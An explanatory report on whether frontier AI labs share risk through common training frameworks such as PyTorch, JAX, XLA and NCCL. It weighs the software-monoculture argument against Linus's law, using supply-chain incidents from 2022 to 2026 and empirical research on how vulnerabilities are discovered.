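# Shared machine-learning training frameworks: common exposure, public scrutiny and the case for separate stacks

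## What training frameworks are and how one flaw can reach several labs

A training framework is software that engineers use to define an AI model and train it across many processors. The best-known open-source frameworks for large models are PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and JAX, which Google develops. A framework relies on lower layers of software, including compilers, numerical libraries, libraries that move data between machines, and drivers for the chips. The framework and these layers together are called a stack.

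The companies that train the most capable models (labs, for short) rarely write all of this themselves. They build on code published by other projects, which are upstream of the labs, while the labs are downstream. Several labs use the same upstream projects, so one flaw there could reach several of them. A software monoculture is a population of systems that mostly run the same software and so share its flaws. The opposing many-eyes argument is that the more people examine a piece of code, the sooner someone finds and fixes its flaws. Whether labs would do better with separate stacks depends on which effect is stronger, and judging that requires first knowing what the labs actually share.

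Sharing a framework differs from sharing a model. When many organisations build products on the same AI model, its mistakes turn up in all of them because every product relies on the same learned numbers. Two labs that both train in PyTorch share software but still produce different models, because their data, designs and training methods differ. A fault in that software might damage both models, or it might leave them intact but let an intruder into the clusters that hold them.

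### One training step, layer by layer

Training repeats one step many times. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the software measures the error. The software then works backwards to calculate the gradients, which are how much each of the model's adjustable numbers contributed to that error. An optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the numbers slightly. On a large cluster, each chip handles part of the work, so the chips must exchange results before the step is complete.

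Nearly all of the arithmetic operates on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. In PyTorch, an engineer requests a tensor operation, such as matrix multiplication, in a line of Python. Python is too slow to do the arithmetic, so the call passes immediately into C++. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces this route for `logaddexp`, which computes log(eᵃ + eᵇ). An automatically generated C++ function looks up the operation and passes it to a component called the dispatcher.

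The dispatcher chooses which code will do the work. As Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, explains, every tensor carries a set of keys that mark, among other things, the kind of chip it sits on. For each call the dispatcher computes

active keys = (keys on the tensors ∪ keys the context switches on) − keys the context excludes

and runs the code for the highest-ranking key that remains. Some keys stand for a mode, which intercepts the operation, does something to it and passes it on. One mode, autograd, handles the backward calculation of gradients. Another, autocast, lowers the precision of matrix multiplications to make them faster and raises the precision of sums to keep them accurate. A mistake inside a mode could therefore affect many operations at once.

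At the lowest level, the operation becomes one or more kernels, small programs that run on the chip. On NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), many kernels come from NVIDIA's own libraries, cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for common neural-network operations. Engineers write others by hand, often in Triton, a language with its own compiler for GPU kernels. PyTorch can run operations one at a time, or capture a long sequence and pass it to a compiler, which merges steps to save time. Once the gradients are computed, another NVIDIA library, NCCL, combines them across GPUs.

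JAX traces the Python program into an intermediate language called StableHLO, which a compiler called XLA turns into machine code. According to NVIDIA, JAX calls cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL only through XLA. A lab that trains in JAX on NVIDIA hardware therefore avoids PyTorch's dispatcher and compiler but still depends on the same numerical and communication libraries as a PyTorch user.

The overlap looks different on Google's own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets PyTorch programs run on TPUs. It captures the program, translates it into StableHLO and passes it to the XLA compiler instead of the one PyTorch normally uses. The team chose XLA because it had a long record on TPUs and is good at running calculation and communication at the same time. PyTorch users on TPUs therefore rely on the same compiler as JAX users.

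| Layer | PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | JAX on NVIDIA GPUs | PyTorch on TPUs (TorchTPU) | JAX on TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX | PyTorch | JAX |
| Main compiler | TorchInductor, Triton | XLA | XLA | XLA |
| Kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN, hand-written | cuBLAS, cuDNN, hand-written | XLA output, hand-written | XLA output, hand-written |
| Between chips | NCCL | NCCL | TPU interconnect | TPU interconnect |

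The framework's name is therefore a poor guide to how much two labs share. Two PyTorch users on different chips may share less below the top layer than a PyTorch user and a JAX user on the same chips. Labs may also share networking components. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced a protocol for connecting GPUs that the company developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, then released to the whole industry.

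### What the labs have disclosed

Public statements about frameworks are brief and scattered over several years. OpenAI (2020) announced in January that it was standardising on PyTorch, though it would use other frameworks for specific technical reasons. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from August, lists PyTorch and Triton kernels as the software for two models trained on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Google wrote in its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash that it had trained the model with JAX and ML Pathways, Google's system for running one job across many chips. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed PyTorch, JAX and Triton, on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft; its summaries of models from September and October 2026 do not list software. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from June, describes YOLO, an in-house framework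 built on top of PyTorch. Meta has described how PyTorch began there and how version 1.0, in 2018, started to bring research and production into a single framework.

Not every lab depends on PyTorch. In TFiR's *AI Infrastructure Lock-In*, Mark Collier, who directs the foundation that oversees PyTorch, said of the models behind AI agents, "Those models were trained by PyTorch," but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a counterexample. Anthropic's position is mixed. SemiAnalysis estimates that it has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training. If that is right, a good part of Anthropic's training probably goes through XLA, whichever framework its engineers write in.

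A lab that says it uses PyTorch may run little of its code. Microsoft is unusual in giving details. Its engineers say they built YOLO "from scratch" to control everything from kernels to scheduling. They wrote their own matrix-multiplication kernels and their own system for dividing tensors among chips. They also rewrote much of the PyTorch library that saves a model's state during training, keeping only its public interface and the logic for planning a save. Yet YOLO still uses PyTorch's communication layer and NCCL. A flaw in PyTorch's original code for writing saved state might therefore not affect Microsoft at all, while a flaw in NCCL could affect it as much as any other lab.

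Outsiders know this only because Microsoft chose to publish it. Many companies keep a fork, a copy of the source code that they maintain and change, and a fork inside a lab is mostly invisible from outside. Ready-made packages can also differ from the original source code. NVIDIA warns that its JAX container "may also include modifications to the JAX source code". So any count of how many labs a flaw would reach is a guess, and a count based only on framework names will tend to be too high for the upper layers.

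### How code reaches a cluster, and four ways it can go wrong

A framework change usually reaches a lab as an installable package. Upstream maintainers accept the change, a build server creates the package from the source, and a public index such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) hosts it for download. The lab's engineers install the package, often into a container image, which is a single file that bundles a program with the libraries it needs. The cluster then runs that image.

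A lab can put several barriers along this route. Pinning fixes the exact version of each package, and preferably a cryptographic fingerprint of the file as well, so that nothing changes until an engineer edits the list. Mirroring keeps approved packages on an internal server, and every machine must install from there. A fork takes in upstream changes only when someone merges them, and an isolated network cuts the training machines off from the public internet. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS gives its users a sample configuration with a similar form of pinning, which names one PyTorch image by its version, 25.06. Pinning does create recurring work. JAX released ten versions of its NVIDIA plugin between January and October 2025, so a lab that pinned it had to decide about once a month whether to upgrade.

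A malicious release is a published version of a package that contains harmful code added by an attacker. The attacker might take over a maintainer's account or the build server, or upload an impostor under a trusted name. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an impostor upload of this kind, involving the `torchtriton` package in late 2022. Once a lab installs and runs the package, the harmful code has the same permissions as the engineer or the training job. Pinning a package version to a file fingerprint blocks a substituted file, and a mirror that holds back new versions for some days gives others time to report a problem. Isolation makes it hard for the code to send secrets out, but would not stop it from sabotaging the training run. None of these measures helps if the lab has already approved the bad version.

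An exploitable flaw is an accidental error that an attacker can use to run code, read data or stop a system. It arrives in an ordinary release and may go unnoticed for years. Such errors often lie between layers of software, where neither side checks what the other assumes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, describe a PyTorch operation whose Python interface required inputs with a certain number of dimensions, while the C++ code below did not enforce the rule. Errors like this can make a program read or write outside its own memory. An attacker still needs a way to get hostile input to the faulty code, for instance through a model file, a dataset or a network message. Isolated networks and strict limits on outside files reduce those opportunities. Pinning a framework version prolongs exposure, because the flaw remains until someone updates the pin, even after upstream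 has published a fix.

A silent numerical error is a wrong computed result that produces no error message. It can happen without an attacker, for example when a new kernel or a mismatched library produces slightly wrong numbers while training continues and the output looks plausible. CUDA is NVIDIA's base software for its GPUs, and JAX's installation guide warns that CUDA versions older than JAX supports may lead to "errors, or incorrect results". JAX checks the version at start-up, but a user can turn the check off.

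Such errors are hard to find because correct programs can also produce slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Microsoft AI fixes the order everywhere, so that two runs on the same hardware and software produce bit-for-bit identical models. After each code change, its engineers run a set of "golden" configurations and check that the loss, the size of the gradients and checksums of the weights match exactly. Keeping results identical slows training; the engineers disabled a hardware feature that speeds up communication, for example, because it made results vary. The comparison shows only that the numbers changed, so an engineer must judge whether the old or the new ones are right. An error present from the first golden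 run would pass every later test. Isolation and mirroring do not protect against this kind of failure, though a pin keeps new errors out for a while.

A faulty update is a release that unintentionally stops or slows jobs that ran properly before. Unlike a silent numerical error, it is usually easy to notice because it causes crashes or a sharp loss of speed. Some faults are caught before release because the PyTorch Foundation coordinates tests of every proposed change on current hardware. The strongest protection against the rest is pinning a version, which lets a lab try the new one on a few machines and go back if it fails. Pinning offers less protection in the lower layers, since a lab that rents its cluster may have little control over when the cloud provider updates drivers or firmware.

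Pinning also lets each lab choose when to upgrade, so labs adopt new releases at different times. A malicious release that upstream withdrew within hours would affect only the labs that had installed it by then. But an exploitable flaw that has been in the code for three years is likely to be in nearly every lab's pinned version at once.

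## The case against relying on one framework

The worry that one old flaw could be present in almost every installation at once predates today's training frameworks. In September 2003, seven security specialists raised it about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that the near-universal use of one operating system endangered national infrastructure, and that governments should insist on some variety. A trade association that had been warning regulators about Microsoft since the 1990s published the paper, but stressed that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

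### The argument about Windows

By one market researcher's count, Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues described two ways an attack on computers could threaten a whole society. It could hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or it could use each captured machine to attack the next, which they called cascade failure. A country can protect a few indispensable systems by concentrating money and trained people on them, but it can't do this for millions of home and office computers, whose owners are not security experts and do not want to be.

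Cascades happen only when machines are alike. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copied themselves from computer to computer, spread fast because the software on the next computer was so predictable. A second disk protects against a random fault because two disks seldom fail in the same minute, but a second computer with the same flaw falls to the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended diversification, proposing that no operating system should run on more than 50 percent of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

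They also make the argument in terms of insurance. Somebody has to carry any risk that nobody can remove, and its size depends on how probable the failure is and how large the loss would be. In a monoculture, the loss depends on how much still works after everything of one kind has failed. This version of the argument applies to any failure that many systems share, even without a worm or an attacker.

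Another premise is that dominance attracts attackers. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Aucsmith, Geer wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop drew a near-monopoly of the attacks. The reasoning is that an attack that works on nearly every computer is worth more effort than one that works on a few. But Geer and his co-authors also held that Windows had far more flaws than its rivals, so attackers may have picked it because it was common, because it was easy to break into, or both. Their figure of 15 to 35 times as many flaws was an estimate rather than a count. They took Microsoft's operating systems to be four to six times as large as competitors' and assumed that flaws grow with the square of size.

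Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied that diversity costs money. Companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and a company with several platforms must write its own applications for each. He pointed out that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just because a design defect could ground one. Living things vary in their defences but share the same basic biochemistry, and Aucsmith thought computing was already much like this, with varied firewalls and antivirus programs on top of standard interfaces.

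The airline example is a reason for each airline to fly few types of aircraft, but not for all airlines to fly the same types. If each airline bought from a different manufacturer, a design defect would ground only one fleet. Similarly, a lab could keep the savings of using a single framework even if its rivals used different ones. It would lose the savings that come from sharing a framework with outsiders, such as hiring people who already know the tools and using fixes written elsewhere. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 paper with six others, later revised his view of the argument.

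### What carries over to a handful of labs

The premise about shared flaws applies most directly to training frameworks. If two labs run the same numerical library and it contains an error, both have the error. A lab can reduce this shared exposure by rewriting parts of the stack, as Microsoft has done.

Reusing an attack is harder than it was in 2003, because an attacker who finds a flaw in PyTorch still needs a way into each lab to exploit it. A malicious release avoids this problem, because each lab downloads the harmful code itself.

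Frontier labs face no close counterpart to the worms that spread among millions of desktops, because there are only a few labs and a program that had taken over one lab's cluster would have no obvious path to another's. Package maintainers are more exposed to something like a cascade. A thief with one maintainer's credentials can release a poisoned version of that maintainer's package, which steals credentials from whoever installs it. Some of those people maintain packages of their own. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this cycle continues for as long as it yields new credentials.

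Whether a dominant framework attracts attackers depends on who they are. A government that wants a lab's model weights will attack whatever framework the lab runs, so using a rare one does not remove the motive. It may increase the effort needed per lab, since work on that framework cannot be reused against other labs. Criminals who want any credentials from anyone have good reason to target the most downloaded packages. In Geer's terms, the labs look more like the indispensable systems that a defender can surround with trained people. Much of the 2003 report rested on the average user's lack of skill, which hardly applies to the labs.

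Geer and colleagues noted that operators of critical systems put off patches because they cannot risk breaking anything. When the Slammer worm spread, the patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. A lab that pins its framework for the length of a training run accepts the same kind of delay, so the observation fits labs better than it fitted most desktop owners.

The complaint about monopoly fits PyTorch less well than Windows. Microsoft controlled the interfaces of Windows and could change them at will, while anyone may copy PyTorch's source code, repair it and run the repaired version without waiting for an official fix. Geer and colleagues expected that opening Microsoft's interfaces to outside scrutiny would make them safer.

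The proposed 50 percent limit would also be awkward to apply. With so few labs, the result would depend on whether a regulator counted companies, chips or models. The labs could meet a limit on frameworks while most of them still relied on NCCL or XLA.

### A shared failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a product that runs deep inside the operating system to detect intrusions. Windows computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed, less than one percent of all Windows computers. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks.

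CrowdStrike's Falcon failed because one part of it expected 21 input values and another supplied 20, so the program read memory it should not have touched. Yang and colleagues described a similar mismatch between PyTorch's Python interface and the C++ code beneath it. CrowdStrike's error did damage without anyone exploiting it. Macs and Linux machines that ran Falcon kept working, as did Windows machines without it, as the case for diversity would predict.

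So many machines failed within about the same hour partly because they shared code and partly because CrowdStrike delivered this type of file to its customers' computers automatically. Customers could hold back new versions of the Falcon program, but that setting did not cover the file that caused the crashes. Labs decide when to install PyTorch or JAX, so the closer parallel is a driver or firmware update that a cloud provider applies to machines that several labs rent.

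### Attacks on packages around the framework

Attackers have repeatedly compromised packages that engineers install alongside a framework. The `torchtriton` incident of December 2022 came closest to the framework itself. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) for Linux depended on a package of that name, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. Someone uploaded a different package under the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer installed the PyPI copy instead.

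The PyTorch team learned of the fake package on 30 December 2022 and warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build through the installer since 25 December (PyTorch, 2022). The package collected environment variables, private login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. It ran only when a program loaded the Triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default. Stable releases were unaffected, so a lab that trained on them would not have been exposed, though engineers who tried out new features on nightly builds might have been.

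PyTorch Lightning is a separate library that organises PyTorch training code so that engineers write less of it. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. They came out 13 minutes apart, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. Loading the library in a script started the harmful code. It gathered cloud and GitHub credentials and used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other software, the cycle PyPI had described a few weeks earlier.

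Hopper (2026) reported that the security firm Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload. They were reportedly available for about 42 minutes. Lightning is normally downloaded 311,000 times a day, according to Hopper, or about 9,000 times in 42 minutes. The number of infected downloads was probably lower, because installations pinned to an earlier version would not have fetched the new ones. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), gave no count of victims. As of its last update on 12 May, the maintainers were still investigating the root cause.

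LiteLLM is further from training, since developers use it to call AI models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions after obtaining a credential through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put it at about 40 minutes, while PyPI, which quarantined the versions, put it at 2 hours 32 minutes and counted more than 119,000 downloads. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reported an independent count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

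Dividing each count by its period gives about 780 downloads a minute for PyPI and about 1,020 for Hnyk. These rates are fairly close, so the counts differ mainly because the two sources disagree about when the exposure ended. PyPI is the better authority on that because it imposed the quarantine. None of these figures measures the number of organisations, since an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

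PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which allowed the harmful versions. An engineer could therefore have installed the harmful code without choosing LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies.

LiteLLM then built a new release system with isolated environments, stricter checks and signed container images. In October an attacker took over that system. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the intrusion to a file containing a master key, which the company had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. The attacker used the key to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories on 10 October, and redirected the release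 system to their own repository on 21 October.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster, so the attacker could start and approve the release with two engineers' stolen credentials. Jensen and Wang said the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway. Because LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious version, a customer who checked only where the software came from would have accepted it.

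An outside researcher reported the release 26 minutes after it appeared (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). PyPI froze it after 1 hour 43 minutes, and the container images stayed up for almost another hour. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). The malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon credentials to try to find out which AI models the accounts could reach. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

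These packages are outside the core framework, but for theft that matters less than it might seem. Harmful code in a helper library runs with the same permissions as PyTorch would on the same machine, so the risk depends mainly on which machines have the library installed. LiteLLM is more likely to be on a developer's laptop or a server that calls models than on a training cluster. Lightning is used in training scripts, although it does not appear in the frontier labs' published lists of training software. For silent numerical errors, being outside the core matters a great deal, and a record of credential theft cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur in the core.

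### What reached the labs

The March compromise of LiteLLM may have exposed several frontier labs through a supplier. Mercor recruits specialists to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It was unclear how the group got the data, so the link between the LiteLLM compromise and the claimed theft is not fully established.

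Mercor worked inside several labs' data pipelines at once, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach at Mercor may have revealed how those labs select data, label it and plan their training. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the attackers had seen its proprietary training data. Separate training frameworks would have made no difference, because the labs were exposed through a contractor they shared.

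OpenAI has also described two compromises at the company. In one, on 31 March 2026, an automated process that signs its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used web library. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not obtain the signing certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. OpenAI blamed its own settings, which let the process follow a movable version label instead of an exact commit and accept packages no matter how new they were.

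Six weeks later, attackers compromised TanStack, another web library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from source-code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI had already begun introducing a waiting period for new packages, but the two devices did not yet have it. In both incidents, the company found no evidence that attackers had reached user data or intellectual property. Neither library is part of a training stack, so an in-house framework would not have prevented either incident.

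One near miss did involve a core framework, TensorFlow, an older framework from Google. Smith and Ingram describe configuration mistakes in its automated build system that would have let an attacker create malicious releases. A malicious official release of a dominant framework would be much closer to what Geer and colleagues feared than anything that happened to Lightning or LiteLLM.

The public record therefore solidly supports one part of the monoculture argument. Attackers compromised shared packages several times in 2026, and at least one frontier lab was affected. But none of these incidents involved a single flaw in PyTorch, JAX or another core framework that harmed several frontier labs.

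That gap is weak evidence that the core is safe, because some failures are much easier to see than others. Credential thieves who publish to a public index leave download logs and thousands of victims, and outsiders caught both Lightning and the October LiteLLM release within half an hour. Geer warned in 2003 that constant amateur attacks make professional ones harder to notice, and an intruder who wanted a lab's weights would have good reason to be quieter. Accidental failures can also stay hidden. A lab that lost a week of training to a faulty kernel would have little reason to announce it, and another lab with the same problem might never learn that they shared a cause.

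## The case for one widely examined framework

When a lab traces a failed training run to a bug in PyTorch and reports it upstream, the maintainers can fix it for everyone, including labs that had not noticed the problem. If every lab ran a private stack, each would have to find its own bugs. The best-known version of this many-eyes argument is in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of Eric Raymond's late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which describes how programmers across the internet built Linux.

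Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named the rule Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. A bug is shallow if somebody soon understands it and sees how to fix it. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who solves it, and that finding it is harder.

### How more eyes could help

Raymond's main reason was that many people can debug a program at once without getting in each other's way. Ten programmers who must all coordinate with one another have 45 links between them, and *n* programmers have *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten testers need to report only to one coordinator, which makes ten links. Each new tester also uses the program slightly differently, and so may find a bug the others missed.

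A simple model shows how much the numbers could matter. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of noticing a particular flaw within a year, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw, ten people have about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them will find it, and 5,000 people have more than a 99 percent chance. But if the flaw never shows up in ordinary use, ordinary users won't find it, however many there are. The chances also aren't fully independent in practice, since people who use the same tools tend to overlook the same things.

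Users are good at noticing crashes and slowdowns, so faulty updates to a popular framework should not last long. Security companies and academics are more likely than users to find exploitable flaws, and they have more reason to study a program that many people depend on. A bug in PyTorch makes a better publication than a bug in one company's private code, which outsiders usually cannot examine.

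Sharing a framework also spreads the cost of security work. Five labs that could each afford four engineers to check a private stack could together put twenty on a common one, although each lab does best if the other four pay. Repairs take less work too, because the upstream maintainers write a fix once and every user can install it.

Raymond cited Linux as evidence for the law. If the law were false, he argued, such a complex system with so many contributors should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, yet Linux machines ran for months or years without stopping. That is an argument about reliability rather than security, because a server with an exploitable flaw can also run for years.

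### Schneier's second thoughts

Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, attacked the 2003 paper about Windows when it appeared, and in 2010 he and Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote it, returned to the dispute. In his half of the exchange, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier still held that monocultures are dangerous but found three flaws in the original analysis.

The paper treated computers with the same software as identical. Schneier noted that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. The rest had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings or patches. Labs vary in the same way, and some also run modified code. But these differences protect only against attacks that have to get past them. A firewall doesn't stop a faulty kernel from multiplying matrices incorrectly, so two well-defended labs using the same faulty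 kernel would both get wrong numbers.

Schneier's second objection, like Aucsmith's, was the cost of diversity, although he thought running two systems would take less than twice the expertise. He judged one system locked down by experts to be far safer than two run by less expert staff. This point applies less to frontier labs, which can afford better staff than most companies, but maintaining a private compiler still takes time they could spend securing the cluster.

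His last objection was that a small amount of diversity gives little protection. Potatoes in South America survived disease because farmers grew hundreds of varieties, but a company can choose among only two or three operating systems. Running two can make a network less secure, because an intruder needs to break only the weaker one.

This reasoning suits a single organisation with two systems better than two separate labs. Suppose each framework has an independent 10 percent chance per year of a flaw that leads to a breach at every lab using it. If two labs share a framework, the chance that both suffer a breach is 10 percent. If they use different frameworks, that chance falls to 1 percent, but the chance that at least one lab suffers a breach rises from 10 to 19 percent. The average number of breaches is the same in both cases.

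The many-eyes argument implies that separate frameworks would each be riskier, because fewer people would examine each one. If the risk doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the average number of breaches would also double, and the chance of at least one would be 36 percent. The chance of both would be 4 percent, compared with 10 percent for a shared framework. Two frameworks can therefore be much better than one at preventing a joint failure, even though they make individual failures more common.

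### Users, contributors, reviewers and specialists

Whether extra scrutiny lowers the risk depends on who provides it. Users run the program, contributors change it, reviewers read changes before the project accepts them, and security specialists look for ways to abuse it. Researchers testing Linus's law have mostly counted only one of these groups.

A framework that millions of users have made stable may still be easy to attack, because finding ordinary bugs may not clear out security flaws. In a 2015 study, Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities discovered after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Code with more bugs before release tended to have more vulnerabilities afterwards, but the link was weak, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities.

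Researchers have studied contributors the most. In *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008), Meneely and Williams examined the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They collected about 15 months of changes, in which 557 developers worked on 10,454 files, and marked the files where someone later found a security flaw. In 2009 they used the same kernel to test Linus's law. According to their abstract, also in the RIT list, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files.

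Meneely repeated the analysis with newer reports in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) and found that 44.4 percent of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, against 2.9 percent of the others. But only about 60 files had that many developers, and they accounted for 9.5 percent of the vulnerable files. Meneely and Williams found a milder version of the pattern in PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In both projects and in the kernel, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as other files.

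The extra developers may not have caused the flaws. Vulnerable kernel files had undergone 14.2 changes on average, compared with 4.0 for other files, and each change can introduce a mistake. Important files probably attract both more developers and more people looking for flaws. Since the researchers could count only known vulnerabilities, some of the link between developer numbers and flaws may even reflect closer scrutiny.

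One result from the 2009 study fits Linus's law better. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if otherwise largely separate groups of developers had worked on them. Meneely and Williams took this as support for the law, because such groups do not share what they know. Familiarity with the code also seems to matter. In a 2013 study of the Apache web server, Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities to the 124 changes that had introduced them, and a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to that code.

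Later work on contributors also found no support for the law. Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, used automated tools to look for flaws in seven Java projects and almost one hundred Python projects. Java files with more contributors tended to have more flaws. For the Python projects, they used the number of forks as a stand-in for the number of developers and found no relationship with flaws. Forks are a rough measure, though, because many people copy a project without reading its code.

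Reviewers come closer to what Raymond had in mind, because their job is to read code and point out problems. In 2014 Meneely and colleagues analysed 159,254 Chromium code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviewers had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size, though again, difficult files may simply attract more reviewers. The reviewers' experience seems to have mattered more than their number, because files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

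Most reviewers may not be thinking about security at all. In the Chromium cases that *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (2016) covers, only about 1 percent of reviewers' comments were about security.

The case for a shared framework looks stronger when we count the people who actually report vulnerabilities. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues studied the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software, including the Firefox browser. They identified 2,193 people and organisations that reported 4,756 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), about 84 percent of all the entries for the four projects.

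About 20 percent of the reporters produced 80 percent of the reports, but in a typical year about half of those who reported a flaw in Linux or Mozilla were first-time reporters. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that the projects need both a dedicated core and a large crowd of occasional helpers. Many of the most productive reporters specialised, some in memory errors and others in faults in protections such as permissions and encryption.

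Most of these people came from outside the projects. The researchers could trace a third of Mozilla's CVEs to internal reporters, and less than a tenth of the CVEs in each of the other projects. Google was among the largest outside contributors to both Mozilla and Linux. A lab that moved to a private stack would keep its own specialists but lose nearly all such outsiders. It could attract some back by paying for reported flaws, as Mozilla does, but would be unlikely to get the same steady supply of newcomers.

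However, a popular project does not necessarily get this kind of attention. Only 35 percent of the human reporters had contributed code to any of the four projects, and only 83 of the 2,193 had reported flaws in more than one. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore warned against using a project's number of users or developers to estimate how hard people are looking for vulnerabilities. The four projects they studied are among the largest and longest-lived in open source, so a smaller library deep in a training stack may have far fewer reporters.

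Publishing source code does not guarantee that anyone examines it. Guido Schryen's *Is open source security a myth* found no significant difference between open and closed software in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors patched them. For labs, the benefit of PyTorch or JAX would therefore come from the specialists who study it, and the licence only makes their work easier.

### Whether old code grows safer

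If specialists keep removing flaws from code that barely changes, fewer should remain each year. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), looked for this effect in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998, and searched old copies of the code to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities had first appeared.

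Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code when the study period began, partly because 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since version 2.3. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that the expected rate of reports had dropped from one every 20 days to one every 42, and that about two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities had been found by the end.

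OpenBSD's code did improve with age, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original vulnerabilities, even though OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the decline in discoveries might be due to waning interest. Earlier work by Eric Rescorla had found no convincing decline in three of four other operating systems, although Ozment and Schechter considered its dates less reliable.

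OpenBSD's record is a reason not to discard old code lightly. A lab that rewrites its stack loses the benefit of the years spent finding flaws in the shared one, and its new code brings undiscovered flaws of its own. The shared framework's advantage is smaller where it changes quickly, because people have had little time to find the flaws in new code, whether it is shared or private.

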